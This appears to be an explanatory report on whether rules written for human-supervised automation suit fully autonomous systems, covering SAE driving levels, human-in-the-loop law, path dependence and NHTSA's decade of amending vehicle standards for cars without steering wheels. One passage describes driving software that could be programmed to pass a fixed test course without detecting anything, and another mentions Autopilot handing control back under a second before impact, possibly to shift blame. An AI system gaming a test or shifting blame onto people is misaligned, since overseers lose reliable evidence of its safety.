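# Regulations built for assistive AI and their fitness for fully autonomous agents

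## How rules come to depend on a human, and why they can be hard to change

Legislators and agencies wrote many of the laws, regulations and technical standards on automated systems for tools that help a person with work such as driving a car, reading a medical scan or sorting job applications. Under these rules, a driver, doctor or official supervises the system, reviews its advice or makes the final decision, and the duties fall on that person. Engineers now build systems that work without that person, such as taxis with nobody at the wheel and AI agents that finish long tasks without anyone approving the steps.

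Some of the older rules fit fully autonomous agents well enough, but others fit badly and may survive for years because firms, courts and officials have arranged their work around them. Judging whether this has happened to a particular rule requires some terms from engineering and law, and one idea from economic history.

### Assistive and autonomous systems

An assistive system advises or helps a person who remains responsible for the task. An autonomous system carries out the task without a person reviewing each decision or standing ready to take over.

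*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes a route planner that assists a user who is visiting a relative. The user enters a start and a destination, the program offers the fastest route and the most fuel-efficient one, and the user picks. If the user instead gave the errand to an agent with access to a calendar and a bank card, the agent could choose a free weekend, buy a train ticket and write to the relative, and the user would learn of the plan from the receipt. The user might have chosen the same trip, but nobody would have reviewed the decision before it took effect, so a law that depends on who chose the train would be harder to apply.

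Chiodo and colleagues use a tool from computability theory to define the intermediate degrees of human involvement precisely. They treat the person as an "oracle", a source that the program may consult during a computation, and they count a consultation as real only if the person's answer can change the output. In trivial monitoring, there are no real consultations and the person can only stop the program. In an endpoint action, the program consults the person once and returns the answer as its result. In involved interaction, there is more than one real consultation, with no limit fixed in advance. A planner that offers a single route to accept or reject therefore gives its user less influence than one that offers four, though a statute would probably describe both users as being in charge.

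### The SAE levels

The best-known scale of this kind is for driving. It comes from J3016, a standard published by the engineering society SAE International. The current edition is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The standard divides the moment-to-moment work of driving into steering, controlling speed, and watching the road and responding to events. A feature's level depends on who does each part and who handles the "fallback", the response when the system fails or leaves the conditions it was designed for.

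At Level 0 the driver does everything. Automatic emergency braking still counts as Level 0 because it steps in only for a moment. A Level 1 system either steers or controls speed, as adaptive cruise control does, and the driver does the rest. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed at the same time, but it cannot recognise every event on the road, so the driver has to keep watching and take over immediately when necessary.

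At Level 3, the system does all of the driving within set conditions, such as slow stop-and-go motorway traffic. The person may stop watching the road but must respond when the system alerts them, and the alert must come early enough for a proper response. A Level 4 system also handles its own failures. If nobody responds, it brings the car to a safe stop, typically on the shoulder, so the person in the driver's seat is a passenger and may sleep. It still works only in set conditions, which can be very easy. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks, for example, have run at Level 4 for decades. A Level 5 system has no such limits and could drive wherever an ordinary human driver reasonably could.

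The important break comes between Levels 2 and 3, where the job of watching the road passes from the person to the machine. SAE International's *Automated Driving* (2014), a short summary of the first edition, singles out the same point. From Level 3 upward the standard uses the term automated driving system, or ADS. A Level 3 car has an ADS but is not autonomous in the sense defined above, since somebody must still stand ready. So a rule that relies on a human has a supervisor to rely on up to Level 2 and a backup at Level 3. At Level 4 it has nobody, at least while the system drives. (SAE International itself avoids the word "autonomous", partly because some people keep it for full automation while others apply it to every level.)

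J3016 is a taxonomy, not a safety standard, and it "imposes no requirements" on anyone. No test can establish a feature's level, because the level depends on what the manufacturer intends the system and the person to do. Under the standard, a Level 3 driver who has fallen asleep still counts as the person ready to take over, and a Level 4 prototype stays at Level 4 even with a test driver in it. The level also does not measure how well a system performs.

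This makes the levels an awkward foundation for law. The 2014 summary described them as "technical rather than legal", but one stated purpose of the 2021 edition is to help settle questions of scope in laws and regulations. If a legislature attaches duties to a level, the manufacturer's description of its own product helps determine which duties apply, and this has become disputed in California. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, found that policymakers, carmakers and buyers all use the scale, but that its coverage does not match their needs. They also concluded that a clearly better scale would be hard to propose. The 2021 edition was still current in August 2026.

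### The human in the loop

*Humans in the Loop*, a legal paper by Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), defines a human in the loop as an individual who takes part in one particular decision together with an algorithm. A doctor who chooses whether to use a diagnostic program for a patient meets the definition, as does a pilot who shares the flying with an autopilot. An employer whose software rejects applicants without anyone reviewing the rejections has no human in the loop.

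The definition does not require the person to be effective. Crootof and colleagues left that requirement out on purpose, because lawmakers often put someone into a process without checking that the person can do the job. They also think the definition is misleading, because its focus on a single decision hides the people who design the system, choose its training data and decide where to use it. Whether a human is in the loop also depends on how one describes the task. If a lift's task is to travel to the requested floor, the human left the loop when lift operators disappeared, but if the task includes choosing the floor, the passenger is in the loop on every trip. Human oversight is a broader concept than having a human in the loop. It covers any duty to let people understand, monitor, override and stop a system, whether or not they review each decision.

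Some laws explicitly require a human. Colorado agencies may use facial recognition for decisions with legal effects on individuals only if a trained person with authority to change the decision reviews it. The researcher Ben Green, cited by Crootof and colleagues, counted more than forty policies that require human oversight of government algorithms.

In other cases the law only encourages a human presence, and may do so by accident. If courts tend to hold the person at the controls liable, a manufacturer has a reason to keep one there. American public bodies have a similar incentive, because adding a human decision-maker makes it harder to challenge an algorithm on due process grounds. Teachers in Houston won a due process argument against an algorithm that scored their performance because they could not find out how it reached its scores.

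Other rules depend on a human only because their drafters assumed one would be there. The road traffic conventions of 1949 and 1968 require every vehicle to have a driver able to control it, but the drafters in 1949 were not taking a position on driverless taxis. Rules on who may write a prescription make much the same assumption, as does almost any provision that refers to "a person". These assumptions need particular attention because there is no reason behind them to examine. When a legislature has deliberately required a human, the record usually contains some reason, and one can ask whether it still applies.

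The absence of a rule also affects whether a human is involved. No American rule requires a person to approve each trade on a stock exchange, and algorithms now complete most trades, some within millionths of a second. Crootof and colleagues point out that a regulator could have required human approval. They write that the law on human involvement is frequently "incidental and path-dependent".

### Path dependence

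Path dependence occurs when an early choice makes it harder to change course later, so the choice persists after better options appear. The standard example is the typewriter keyboard, which Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) used to introduce the idea to many economists.

Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a typewriter patent in 1867 and spent years rearranging the keys so that the metal typebars would jam less often. The arms maker Remington took over the machine in 1873 and nearly completed today's QWERTY layout. At the start of the 1880s there were perhaps 5,000 of these machines in the United States. Rival designs, some of which had no typebars, soon eliminated the jamming. One rival keyboard had a main row of ten letters that could spell over 70 percent of English words. The industry was nonetheless settling on QWERTY by the mid-1890s.

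David starts with touch typing, which arrived late in the 1880s and which its teachers adapted to Remington's QWERTY layout from the beginning. A typewriter was now worth more if many people could type on it, and a typing skill was worth more if many offices had the matching machine, which David calls technical interrelatedness. This brought economies of scale, because each new QWERTY typist lowered the cost of using QWERTY for everyone else. The investment in training was also nearly irreversible. Manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, but retraining typists was expensive, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists.

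David draws on W. Brian Arthur's work on competing technologies, which provides the mathematics behind this. Suppose an urn holds one red and one blue ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour. Each draw makes its colour more likely next time. After one red the chance of red is 2/3, and after two it is 3/4. The share of red balls eventually settles, but it may settle anywhere between 0 and 1. Arthur and his co-authors also studied a more general urn with unbounded increasing returns, meaning that the advantage of a choice keeps growing as more people make it. They proved that the share of a single colour then tends to 100 percent with probability one, though nobody can tell at the outset which colour it will be.

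Laws resemble keyboard layouts in some respects. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, extended the argument about keyboards to institutions, beginning with how shared experience gives people matching expectations and so lets them coordinate without anyone directing them. If every car has a driver, the police know whom to stop and the insurer knows whom to cover. In the 1890s, firms found it easier to change typewriters than to retrain typists, and firms now face a similar choice between changing the machine and changing the law. A firm can put an attendant in the driver's seat within a week, whereas a legislature may need years to rewrite the traffic code, so the firm adapts the machine to the law. International rules can be harder still to change, because a country may hesitate to change its rules unless others do too. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence*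 gives a similar example from railway gauges, where a railway is reluctant to convert its track unless the neighbouring lines convert theirs.

The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in 2000 that politics is if anything more prone to lock-in than markets are, even though a parliament can change a rule for everyone at once and nobody was in charge of the typewriter market. Those who gain from a rule can use public authority to protect it, politicians think more about the next election than the long term, and designers of institutions often deliberately make them hard to amend. Politics also lacks competitors who profit by offering something better. The legal scholar Oona Hathaway made a related case about courts in 2001. Judges who follow precedent build each ruling on earlier ones, so the order in which disputes happen to arrive can shape the law for a long time.

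Lewin (2001), in *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY*, reviews the criticism by the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis of both the accuracy of the keyboard story and the theory based on it. They disputed the evidence that the rival layout August Dvorak patented in 1932 was much faster, including the wartime Navy trials in which, on David's account, retraining paid for itself within ten days. They also argue more generally that persistence proves very little. An old choice may persist because it is as good as any other, or it may look mistaken only with hindsight. Or people may have known of a better option, been able to reach it at a worthwhile cost, and still not have taken it. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that only in this last case has anything gone wrong that a policymaker could have fixed.

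David (1997), in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, replied that this classification is of limited use to historians and misleading about policy. He may be right about historians, but for judging a regulation, the objection he was answering seems to me common sense, and it sets a demanding standard.

A rule that requires a human backup while machines often fail still serves its purpose, so it is not locked in. The cost of changing a rule can also justify keeping it. According to the online notebook *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, staying with the old option remains an equilibrium unless the discounted value of the gain exceeds the cost of switching. Suppose a new rule would save $10 million a year forever, which is worth $200 million at a discount rate of 5 percent. If the change costs $300 million in new tests, retraining and litigation, a legislature makes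 no mistake by keeping the old rule, even if a different rule would have been better at the start.

### Autonomous systems under existing rules

Borson and Xu (2022) apply this idea to autonomous systems in *A Path Dependent Approach for Characterizing the Legal Governance of Autonomous Systems*. They expect regulators to treat self-driving cars as cars and diagnostic software as a medical device, whereas much writing on the subject treats autonomy as one thing that needs one body of rules. They reason that a new approach requires officials to gather information, train staff and persuade others, so adapting the existing approach takes fewer resources even where the result is worse.

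To predict the outcome in a given field, they ask who regulates it, by what means (voluntary standards, insurance, negligence law or specific requirements), and how compliance is enforced. They then apply these questions to aircraft, cars and medical devices, and a requirement that a machine fail safely takes a different form in each. The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft designs itself, would probably set a performance goal and demand evidence that the design meets it. The Department of Transportation might instead prescribe equipment, such as a camera plus a laser sensor, and let carmakers certify their own compliance. State courts could add to these requirements by finding a manufacturer negligent.

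Borson and Xu's clearest evidence comes from drones. In 2022 the aviation agency had no provision for truly autonomous flight. It required a remote pilot who could take over manually, and its proposed criteria for larger drones started from those for piloted aircraft. Borson and Xu think adapting existing rules works reasonably well for gradual change, as when an autopilot takes on a little more of the flying. With a radically new technology, they expect regulators to apply old rules where they do not fit, such as by requiring an operator for a machine that would do better without one. They suggest regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test a product under supervision without meeting every existing rule.

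Borson and Xu acknowledge that their judgments are descriptive and predictive, and their three fields do show new rules growing out of old ones. But new rules would also resemble old ones if the old ones were good. The article does not measure what any change would have cost, so it does not answer the challenge from Liebowitz and Margolis, which requires a closer look at individual rules.

### Three ways for a rule to fail

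A rule written on the assumption that a human is involved can forbid a system that may be safe. If a treaty requires a driver and a court interprets "driver" to mean a human being, a driverless car is illegal however well it drives. If the car is in fact dangerous, there is good reason to keep it off the road, even if the rule's drafters never considered that danger.

A rule's dependence on a human can also leave a system ungoverned. As Borson and Xu describe American law, federal standards cover the vehicle's equipment, while the states license drivers and set the rules of the road. When software drives, there is no human driver to license, and equipment standards for mirrors or brakes don't cover whether the software yields to pedestrians. Unless someone writes a new rule, neither system covers how well the software drives. This gap is easy to overlook because companies have no reason to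 complain about a missing duty.

A rule that depends on a human can also blame a person who had no real control. Madeleine Elish, a researcher on technology and society, called this the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human takes the blame, which protects the technology.

Crootof and colleagues explain how liability law can produce such an arrangement. A split-second emergency is the worst time to hand a car to a human, yet a developer who fears a lawsuit has an incentive to do it then, because the driver is then more likely to be held liable. They cite a finding by American safety investigators that Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature, gave up control less than one second before impact in sixteen known cases. At 110 kilometres an hour a car travels about 30 metres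 in a second, so the driver has almost no chance to prevent a crash, whatever the reason for the handover. Crootof and colleagues add that Tesla may have intended to shift the blame. The timing alone cannot prove this, because a system that switches off when it reaches its limits would leave the same record.

Some drivers who take the blame are not scapegoats. Someone who ignores the road for ten minutes at Level 2 has neglected a job that was possible to do, at least for a while. The definitions of Chiodo and colleagues help to separate the cases by whether the person ever had a decision to make that could have changed the result. In practice, it also matters whether the person had time to make that decision, which the mathematics leaves out.

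A single rule may fail in more than one of these ways, and fixing one failure can cause another. For example, a regulator might lift a ban on driverless vehicles on condition that an attendant sits inside. If the attendant cannot intervene in time, the condition exposes them to blame for crashes they could not prevent.

### What to ask of each rule

Judging a rule requires knowing what role its text assumed a person would play, whether as a supervisor, a backup, a reviewer of advice, or just someone for the law to address. It also requires knowing whether the rule failed once the person was gone, and how. Some rules will turn out to have held, perhaps because they described a result without saying who should achieve it.

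The last question is whether a failed rule stayed in place because it was hard to change. Answering it requires knowing when officials learned of the mismatch, whether a workable replacement was available, and what held it up. Manufacturers with settled test procedures, treaty partners who must move together, and a crowded legislative calendar all suggest path dependence. Genuine doubt about whether the machine was safe suggests otherwise. Exemptions, which permit a firm to depart from a rule that stays in force, make this harder to judge because they let a new system operate and so reduce the pressure to amend the rule. The answers also bear on whether regulators should write rules ahead of a technology or amend them step by step, since writing early is riskier if mistakes are hard to undo.

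## United States vehicle safety standards and cars without a steering wheel

In 2016 the US vehicle safety regulator went through its equipment rules almost line by line for one company and recorded where a car with no human driver would fail them. The agency took another ten years to propose changing some of those rules, including the requirement for a foot-operated brake.

### How the standards work

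The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), an agency of the Department of Transportation, issues the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. Each standard covers one kind of equipment or protection. Standard 135 covers the brakes of light vehicles, 111 the driver's view to the rear, and 208 the protection of people in a crash. A standard sets a minimum level of performance and describes how to test whether a car meets it.

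Manufacturers certify that their cars meet every standard in force on the day they are built. NHTSA does not approve cars before they go on sale, but checks afterwards by testing cars and investigating defects. Enforcement therefore depends heavily on the test procedures, because NHTSA cannot show that a certificate is false if it cannot run the test. The Vehicle Safety Act also requires every standard, including an amended one, to be "objective, practicable, and meet the need for safety", so the agency cannot replace an awkward measurement with an official's opinion that a car seems safe.

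Almost all of the standards predate practicable self-driving cars. NHTSA's *Removing Regulatory Barriers for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2018) explains that they assume a human driver in the left front seat who needs certain controls within reach and certain warning lights in view. They also assume that somebody is in the vehicle, which is wrong for a delivery robot. The regulations define the driver as the occupant who sits "immediately behind the steering control system".

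The standards contain no provision on a car's ability to drive itself, and a manufacturer that keeps the steering wheel, pedals and usual seats can add self-driving software without making certification harder. Certification becomes difficult when the manufacturer removes the controls.

### The letter to Google

In November 2015 Google, whose self-driving project later became Waymo, wrote to NHTSA about a car it was developing with no steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal. Google left these out for safety, because it believed its software would consistently make the best decision and worried that passengers with a pedal would try to overrule it.

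Google suggested several ways to interpret the word "driver". The agency could treat the word as meaningless for this car and ignore the provisions that used it, or it could treat the software as the driver. Where a rule only specified the position of an item, the agency could treat whoever sat in the left front seat as the driver.

NHTSA (2016) replied on 4 February and treated the software as the driver in almost every case. It reasoned that if no occupant can drive the car, the driver is "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving". This reading was generous, but it settled much less than one might expect.

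The brake standard requires that a car's service brakes "shall be activated by means of a foot control". Google maintained that its software could stop the car safely and meet every performance requirement in the standard. NHTSA did not contest this, but pointed out that the software has neither feet nor hands. The car had no foot control, so it would not comply even with the software treated as its driver.

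Standard 101, on controls and displays, requires warning lights to be "visible to" the driver. NHTSA accepted that if the driver is software, the warning must be visible to the software, which would receive it as an electronic signal. The agency also admitted that it had no way to check compliance. A tester can sit belted in a seat and see whether a light is in view, but nobody had worked out an equivalent test for a computer.

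The lighting standard, 108, raised both problems. It requires a turn signal that cancels itself when the steering wheel turns back and that a person can also cancel by hand. Google's car cancelled the signal based on the position of the steering rack, the part that moves the wheels, as an ordinary car does mechanically. NHTSA agreed that it would have intended this if cars without steering wheels had existed when it wrote the rule. But the rule still called for a "manually operated control", which Google's car lacked.

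Interpreting "driver" to mean the software would sometimes have made passengers less safe. The crash protection standard requires a seat-belt warning at the driver's position. If the driver is software, a literal reading requires no reminder for the person in the left front seat. NHTSA recommended an audible warning whenever the car was ready to move and any occupied seat had an unfastened belt, but it could not require one.

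Other provisions caused no trouble. Several use "driver's side" to mean the left of the car, and NHTSA let Google read them that way. The brake standard lets a manufacturer show brake wear either with a device that warns the driver or by making the lining visible from outside the car. Google could choose the second option, which requires only that the lining be visible and doesn't specify who must look at it.

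The letter covered dozens of provisions. The table below follows some of them to 2026.

| Standard | Wording that assumed a human | NHTSA's answer in 2016 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102, gear display | Gear position "in view of the driver" | Software is the driver, but NHTSA has no test | NHTSA proposed an exception in March |
| 104, wipers | Measurements taken from the driver's seat | Google could not certify its car | NHTSA proposed an exception in March |
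| 108, lamps | Beam switch worked by the "driver's hand or foot" | The wording rules the car out | Draft amendment in October |
| 110, tyre placard | Label on the driver's side pillar | The left side will do | NHTSA proposed a change in April |
| 111, rear view | Mirrors and image shown to the driver | Software may receive the view, but NHTSA has no test | NHTSA plans a change |
| 126, stability control | Test measures the angle of the steering wheel | Google could not certify its car | NHTSA plans a change |
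| 135, brakes | "Foot control" | The wording rules the car out | NHTSA proposed a change in June |

The tyre placard is on the list even though NHTSA's letter to Google had already resolved the issue. NHTSA limited its interpretations to the facts Google had described and reserved the right to change them, so another company could not safely rely on them for a different car.

### Why interpretation stops there

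An agency's interpretation explains what an existing rule means. NHTSA acknowledged in the letter that rulemaking is slow and may be poorly suited to fast-moving technology, and that an interpretation might sometimes produce a sensible policy sooner. But an interpretation cannot substantively change a rule or contradict its clear language.

There is a good reason for this limit. To change a standard, the agency has to publish a proposal, take public comments and justify the result. If a letter from its chief counsel could turn "foot control" into "any control", the agency could change every manufacturer's duties without hearing from anyone. The problem is not specific to cars, and a legal system could avoid it only by giving its officials much looser powers.

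In the letter, NHTSA also argued that it must have a test procedure, or some other means of verification, before it can read a standard as allowing a manufacturer to certify. This is easier to dispute than its other argument, because manufacturers do their own certifying, and one with good evidence could arguably certify honestly even if the agency had no test. NHTSA replies that a certificate nobody can check is unenforceable. It was evidently not certain of this, because in 2018 it asked the public whether a manufacturer really cannot certify validly in such a case.

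Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, built a vehicle that has no steering wheel or pedals and looks the same from both ends. In 2022 Zoox certified that the vehicle met federal safety standards, and NHTSA opened an inquiry into that certification. The inquiry ended in August 2025, when Zoox withdrew its statements of compliance and received an exemption to demonstrate the vehicle on public roads.

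### Ten years of small steps

NHTSA had started looking for such problems before Google wrote. In August 2015 it hired the Volpe Center, the Department of Transportation's research centre, to review the standards. Volpe searched them for explicit or implicit references to a human driver, and separately tested them against a range of automated vehicle concepts. According to the 2018 request for comment, Volpe's March 2016 report found few barriers for an automated car of conventional design. Only two standards raised possible issues for such a car. These were 135, because of its foot control, and 114, on theft and rollaway, because it was unclear whether a code sent from a smartphone counted as a key. The report found many more barriers for unconventional designs.

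In January 2018, NHTSA asked for public comments on which standards stood in the way of cars without a steering wheel and what research it needed to amend them. It asked whether a passenger who cannot drive the car should still see the warning lights, whether an emergency stop button would change that answer, and whether the software needs to know that a tyre is underinflated. NHTSA also allowed that some requirements might be worth deleting, since a warning meant for a driver might be of no use to a passenger.

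NHTSA contracted with the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute to develop new test procedures, with General Motors and Nissan taking part. The agency expected robust alternatives within 12 months, but the work took years. The project had examined 81 standards by the time NHTSA released the fourth and final volume.

NHTSA completed one important amendment in this period, a March 2022 rule on occupant protection that it had proposed two years earlier. The rule treated the left front seat of a car without manual controls as a passenger seat and required the same protection there as for a front passenger. It exempted vehicles built to carry only goods from occupant protection requirements. It also tied the term "driver's seat" to the presence of manual controls, which is neater than deciding which seat is the driver's when a computer drives. The rule did not change the braking, lighting or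 visibility standards.

Three more years passed before the agency turned to those. In September 2025 it put three rulemakings on the federal agenda, covering gear displays, wipers and defrosters, and lamps, according to National Law Review's *NHTSA Adds Three Rulemakings That Will Impact Automated Vehicles* (2025). In March 2026 NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) proposed to drop the gear display for automated vehicles that have no manual controls, and its *Modernization of FMVSS No. 103 and FMVSS No. 104* (2026) proposed to exclude the same vehicles from the defrosting and wiping standards. On 1 April the agency proposed to amend the tyre placard standard, with comments open until 1 May, according to National Law Review's *NHTSA's Commitment to a Federal AV Standard* (2026).

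A proposal to drop the brake pedal requirement followed on 25 June, when Popa (2026) reported it in *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*. According to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, a vehicle that only software will ever drive would not need a hand- or foot-operated brake. It would still have to stop within the same distances, but NHTSA would measure them by a different procedure. Cars that keep their manual controls would still have to meet every existing requirement. The 2016 letter had called for this rulemaking ten years and four months earlier.

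The foot brake control remains a legal requirement until a final rule takes effect. On 2 July, J. J. Keller's *Commonsense update to AV brake pedal requirements* (2026), from a publisher of compliance material, mistakenly listed the removal of hand- and foot-operated brake controls among the updates that NHTSA had "made". The mistake is understandable because NHTSA used the present tense in its announcement to describe what the update "removes", but the agency also stated there that it had "commenced rulemaking".

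As of the end of July 2026, NHTSA still described its changes to the gear display, wiper, placard and brake standards as proposals. Its planned changes for mirrors, stability control, and sun visors and warning labels were not yet proposals. NHTSA proposed the lamp changes in late October. Potter's *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode* describes a draft that would extend the lighting standard to cars without a steering wheel or pedals and let manufacturers add blue-green lamps to show that the software is driving. *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reports that the draft would also eliminate manual controls that such vehicles do not need.

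The rules that had become final were mostly minor cleanup. *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a review by the law firm Covington, records fourteen final rules of 3 June that removed obsolete text. It also reports that the sister agency that regulates trucking proposed three deregulatory changes on 30 May 2025 and finished them on 22 June 2026, almost 13 months later. The 2022 occupant rule took 24 months. If the brake rule takes as long as the occupant rule, it will become final in about June 2028.

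NHTSA agreed in 2016 that no safety standard expressly requires a steering wheel. The need for one arises indirectly from provisions on other subjects, such as a turn signal that cancels with the wheel's rotation or a stability test that measures its angle. Officials and reporters have nonetheless spoken of a steering wheel requirement, and in July 2026 the head of NHTSA said the agency would "absolutely" consider ending it, according to Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026). No single deletion would remove it, which is part of the reason the work has gone standard by standard.

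### The Zoox exemption

A manufacturer that cannot wait for an amendment can ask for an exemption. The law allows NHTSA to exempt a limited number of vehicles for a limited time on several grounds, including that they are at least as safe overall as vehicles that comply. In its 2016 letter, NHTSA repeatedly invited Google to apply. In 2020 Nuro, a delivery company, became the first to obtain such an exemption for an automated vehicle, which was small and had no room for people.

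Zoox obtained the first exemption for a robotaxi that carries paying passengers. The notice by NHTSA (2026) exempts the car from parts of eight standards between 31 July 2026 and 31 July 2028: windscreen defrosting, wipers, lamps, rear visibility, brakes, interior impact, glazing and crash protection. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* gives the limit as 2,500 vehicles a year, or 5,000 over the two years.

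Two of the eight standards cover the same field as the 2022 occupant rule. NHTSA's list of planned amendments includes sun visors and warning labels under 201 and 208, and Zoox's application included an appendix on its airbag label, so these small items probably explain at least part of the exemption. Stability control is not among the eight, although NHTSA agreed in 2016 that a car without a steering wheel could not pass the test as written. Presumably Zoox or the agency has since found a way around that.

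The grant's conditions are unusual. NHTSA will issue "Operational Authorizations" to Zoox, which it may update and expand as the driving software matures, so the agency can decide over time what Zoox's cars may do, much as an aviation regulator would. It has no comparable arrangement with other manufacturers. A company that installs driving software in a car with a steering wheel, pedals and ordinary seats needs no exemption from these standards and so receives no such conditions, even if nobody ever sits behind the wheel. Waymo has built its robotaxi service on such cars.

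The federal government watches Zoox's driving closely because Zoox left out the wipers and the brake pedal, which is a strange reason to oversee software. This oversight may not last. NHTSA expects that once it has amended the standards, individual exemptions "may no longer be necessary". The rules about pedals and mirrors currently give the agency this power only over robotaxis that don't comply with them, and the amendments would remove it.

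On the day of the Zoox announcement, NHTSA issued an interim final rule that makes vehicles eligible for an exemption even if the company built them before receiving it. Robomart, which wants to run a low-speed vehicle with no human driver aboard, has an application pending.

### No federal test of the driving

The standards block some designs that may be safe, and they do not test the driving itself. Changing them to allow those designs would do little to address the lack of driving tests.

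The stopping test in the brake proposal shows only that a car can stop when commanded to. The standard does not cover whether the software notices a child stepping into the road and gives the command. NHTSA acknowledged this gap in its June announcement and said it was separately developing requirements for real-world driving.

There is no federal threshold that a driving system must reach before it carries passengers. NHTSA can investigate unsafe behaviour by driving software as a defect and oversee a recall, which usually means a software update, but a defect investigation begins after something has gone wrong. States also decide whether driverless cars may operate on their roads, and California requires permits.

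Such a threshold is hard to write in the form the statute requires because driving software, unlike brakes, can be programmed to pass a known test. In its 2018 request for comment, NHTSA described a test course that simulates a few city blocks, where dummy vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians appear in fixed places at fixed times. A manufacturer could program its car to stop at those places and times, and the car would pass without detecting anything. Varying the scenes at random would prevent this, but two cars may then face tests of different difficulty, which makes the results harder to defend as objective.

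The Office of Management and Budget's agenda of planned federal rules lists an NHTSA rulemaking on assessing the performance of automated driving systems. NHTSA intends to identify "behavioral competencies", meaning things a system must be able to do in traffic, and to assess them with tests that are objective, practicable and repeatable. It also wants measures that predict safety outcomes and track them afterwards. The agenda placed the project at the "prerule" stage and scheduled an advance notice for October 2026, which would ask for comments before the agency proposes any rule. Although the plan is to create new requirements, the agenda classes it as deregulatory on the ground that companies now face a patchwork of state laws.

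NHTSA is also funding a three-year, $5 million consortium with an affiliate of SAE International, the body that defined the driving levels, to gather data for these standards. The consortium started in the summer of 2026. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) linked the effort to mishaps involving cars already in service.

Based on these dates and the estimate for the brake rule, the equipment amendments could be final in 2027 or 2028, but a driving standard is unlikely to be final before 2029. In between, a company could sell any number of cars that have no steering wheel without meeting exemption conditions or passing a federal driving test. The agency could shorten this gap by delaying the amendments until the driving standard is ready, but that would keep blocking designs because of their pedals when the real concern is their software.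 It could also attach conditions to the amendments.

### The SELF DRIVE Act

Congress could deal with both problems at once, and has considered doing so for nearly a decade. The House of Representatives passed a first SELF DRIVE Act in September 2017. It would have raised the cap on exempted vehicles from 2,500 a year to 25,000 and later to 100,000, and barred states from setting their own rules on the design and performance of automated vehicles. The Senate worked on a companion bill but never passed it, partly because of disputes over safety and the right to sue.

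House members took up a new version in early 2026. It would raise the ceiling to 90,000 vehicles a year and require developers to prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that their system is safe enough for its stated use. In mid-2026 Covington was still describing "legislative momentum", and the old ceiling of 2,500 applied when NHTSA granted the Zoox exemption at the end of July.

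The limit on the number of cars matters more than the length of the exemption. A company can test a service with 2,500 cars, but a factory built to mass-produce one model cannot pay for itself at that rate. Congress has followed NHTSA's work without changing its instructions to the agency. In the spending law of March 2024, it asked for a report every six months on research and rulemaking for automated vehicles. NHTSA delivered one of these reports in March 2026 (NHTSA, 2026).

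### Is this path dependence?

NHTSA's foot-control rule was still in force ten years after the agency admitted that it does not suit a car without pedals. This looks like a clear case of path dependence, but it meets Liebowitz and Margolis's strict test only if NHTSA passed up a better rule that it knew of and could have adopted at a worthwhile cost.

NHTSA certainly knew of the problem, and for some provisions it could easily have written a better rule. In 2016 it was already considering whether a car that no human can drive needs windscreen wipers for safety, and its 2026 proposal would except such cars from the wiper standard. That change required no new test. NHTSA published the proposal about six months after putting the subject on its agenda, and nothing in the proposal seems to have depended on discoveries made since 2016.

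The best rival explanation is that hardly anyone needed the change. In 2016 Google had a prototype and nobody had a driverless taxi service. An agency with limited staff is right to put other work ahead of an exception for cars that do not exist. On this account, regulators acted when the technology advanced. The brake proposal came as Zoox was waiting to charge for rides and Tesla was preparing the Cybercab, which also has no steering wheel or pedals. Popa reported the proposal as clearing a path for both companies.

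I find this persuasive for the years up to about 2020 but less so afterwards, because the rules partly shaped the demand. A developer that wanted to get on the road quickly kept the steering wheel, and so had no reason to petition NHTSA. The number of petitions therefore understates how many companies would otherwise have built cars without a steering wheel.

General Motors asked NHTSA in 2018 for an exemption for a car without a steering wheel and later withdrew the request. In 2022 it applied again for the Origin, a shuttle built for its robotaxi subsidiary Cruise. NHTSA had not decided when the company shelved the Origin in 2024, citing regulatory uncertainty about its design as one reason. But a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, California had suspended Cruise's permits, and Cruise was losing a great deal of money, so the Origin might well have failed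 even under rules that suited its design.

There was also technical work to do. For the brake standard, someone had to decide how a tester would command an emergency stop in a car with no pedal. The stability test uses a machine that turns the steering wheel, so a car without one needs another way to receive the same input. The Virginia Tech project had to work through such questions across dozens of standards. If switching takes enough work, it is reasonable to wait. But the difficulty also comes from what David called technical interrelatedness. The wording of a standard, the test procedure and the manufacturer's certificate all depend on one another, so NHTSA cannot change the wording of the brake standard without also changing the test.

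NHTSA has updated its standards for new technology before, which is evidence against a strong claim of lock-in. The 2018 request for comment mentions amendments for electric vehicles in 1994, electronic control systems in 1995 and digital dashboards in 2005. The foot control requirement also has no defenders. In Pierson's account of politics, groups that gain from an old rule protect it, but it is hard to name a group that profits from requiring wipers on a robotaxi. When an administration made deregulation a priority, proposals on five standards appeared in under four months.

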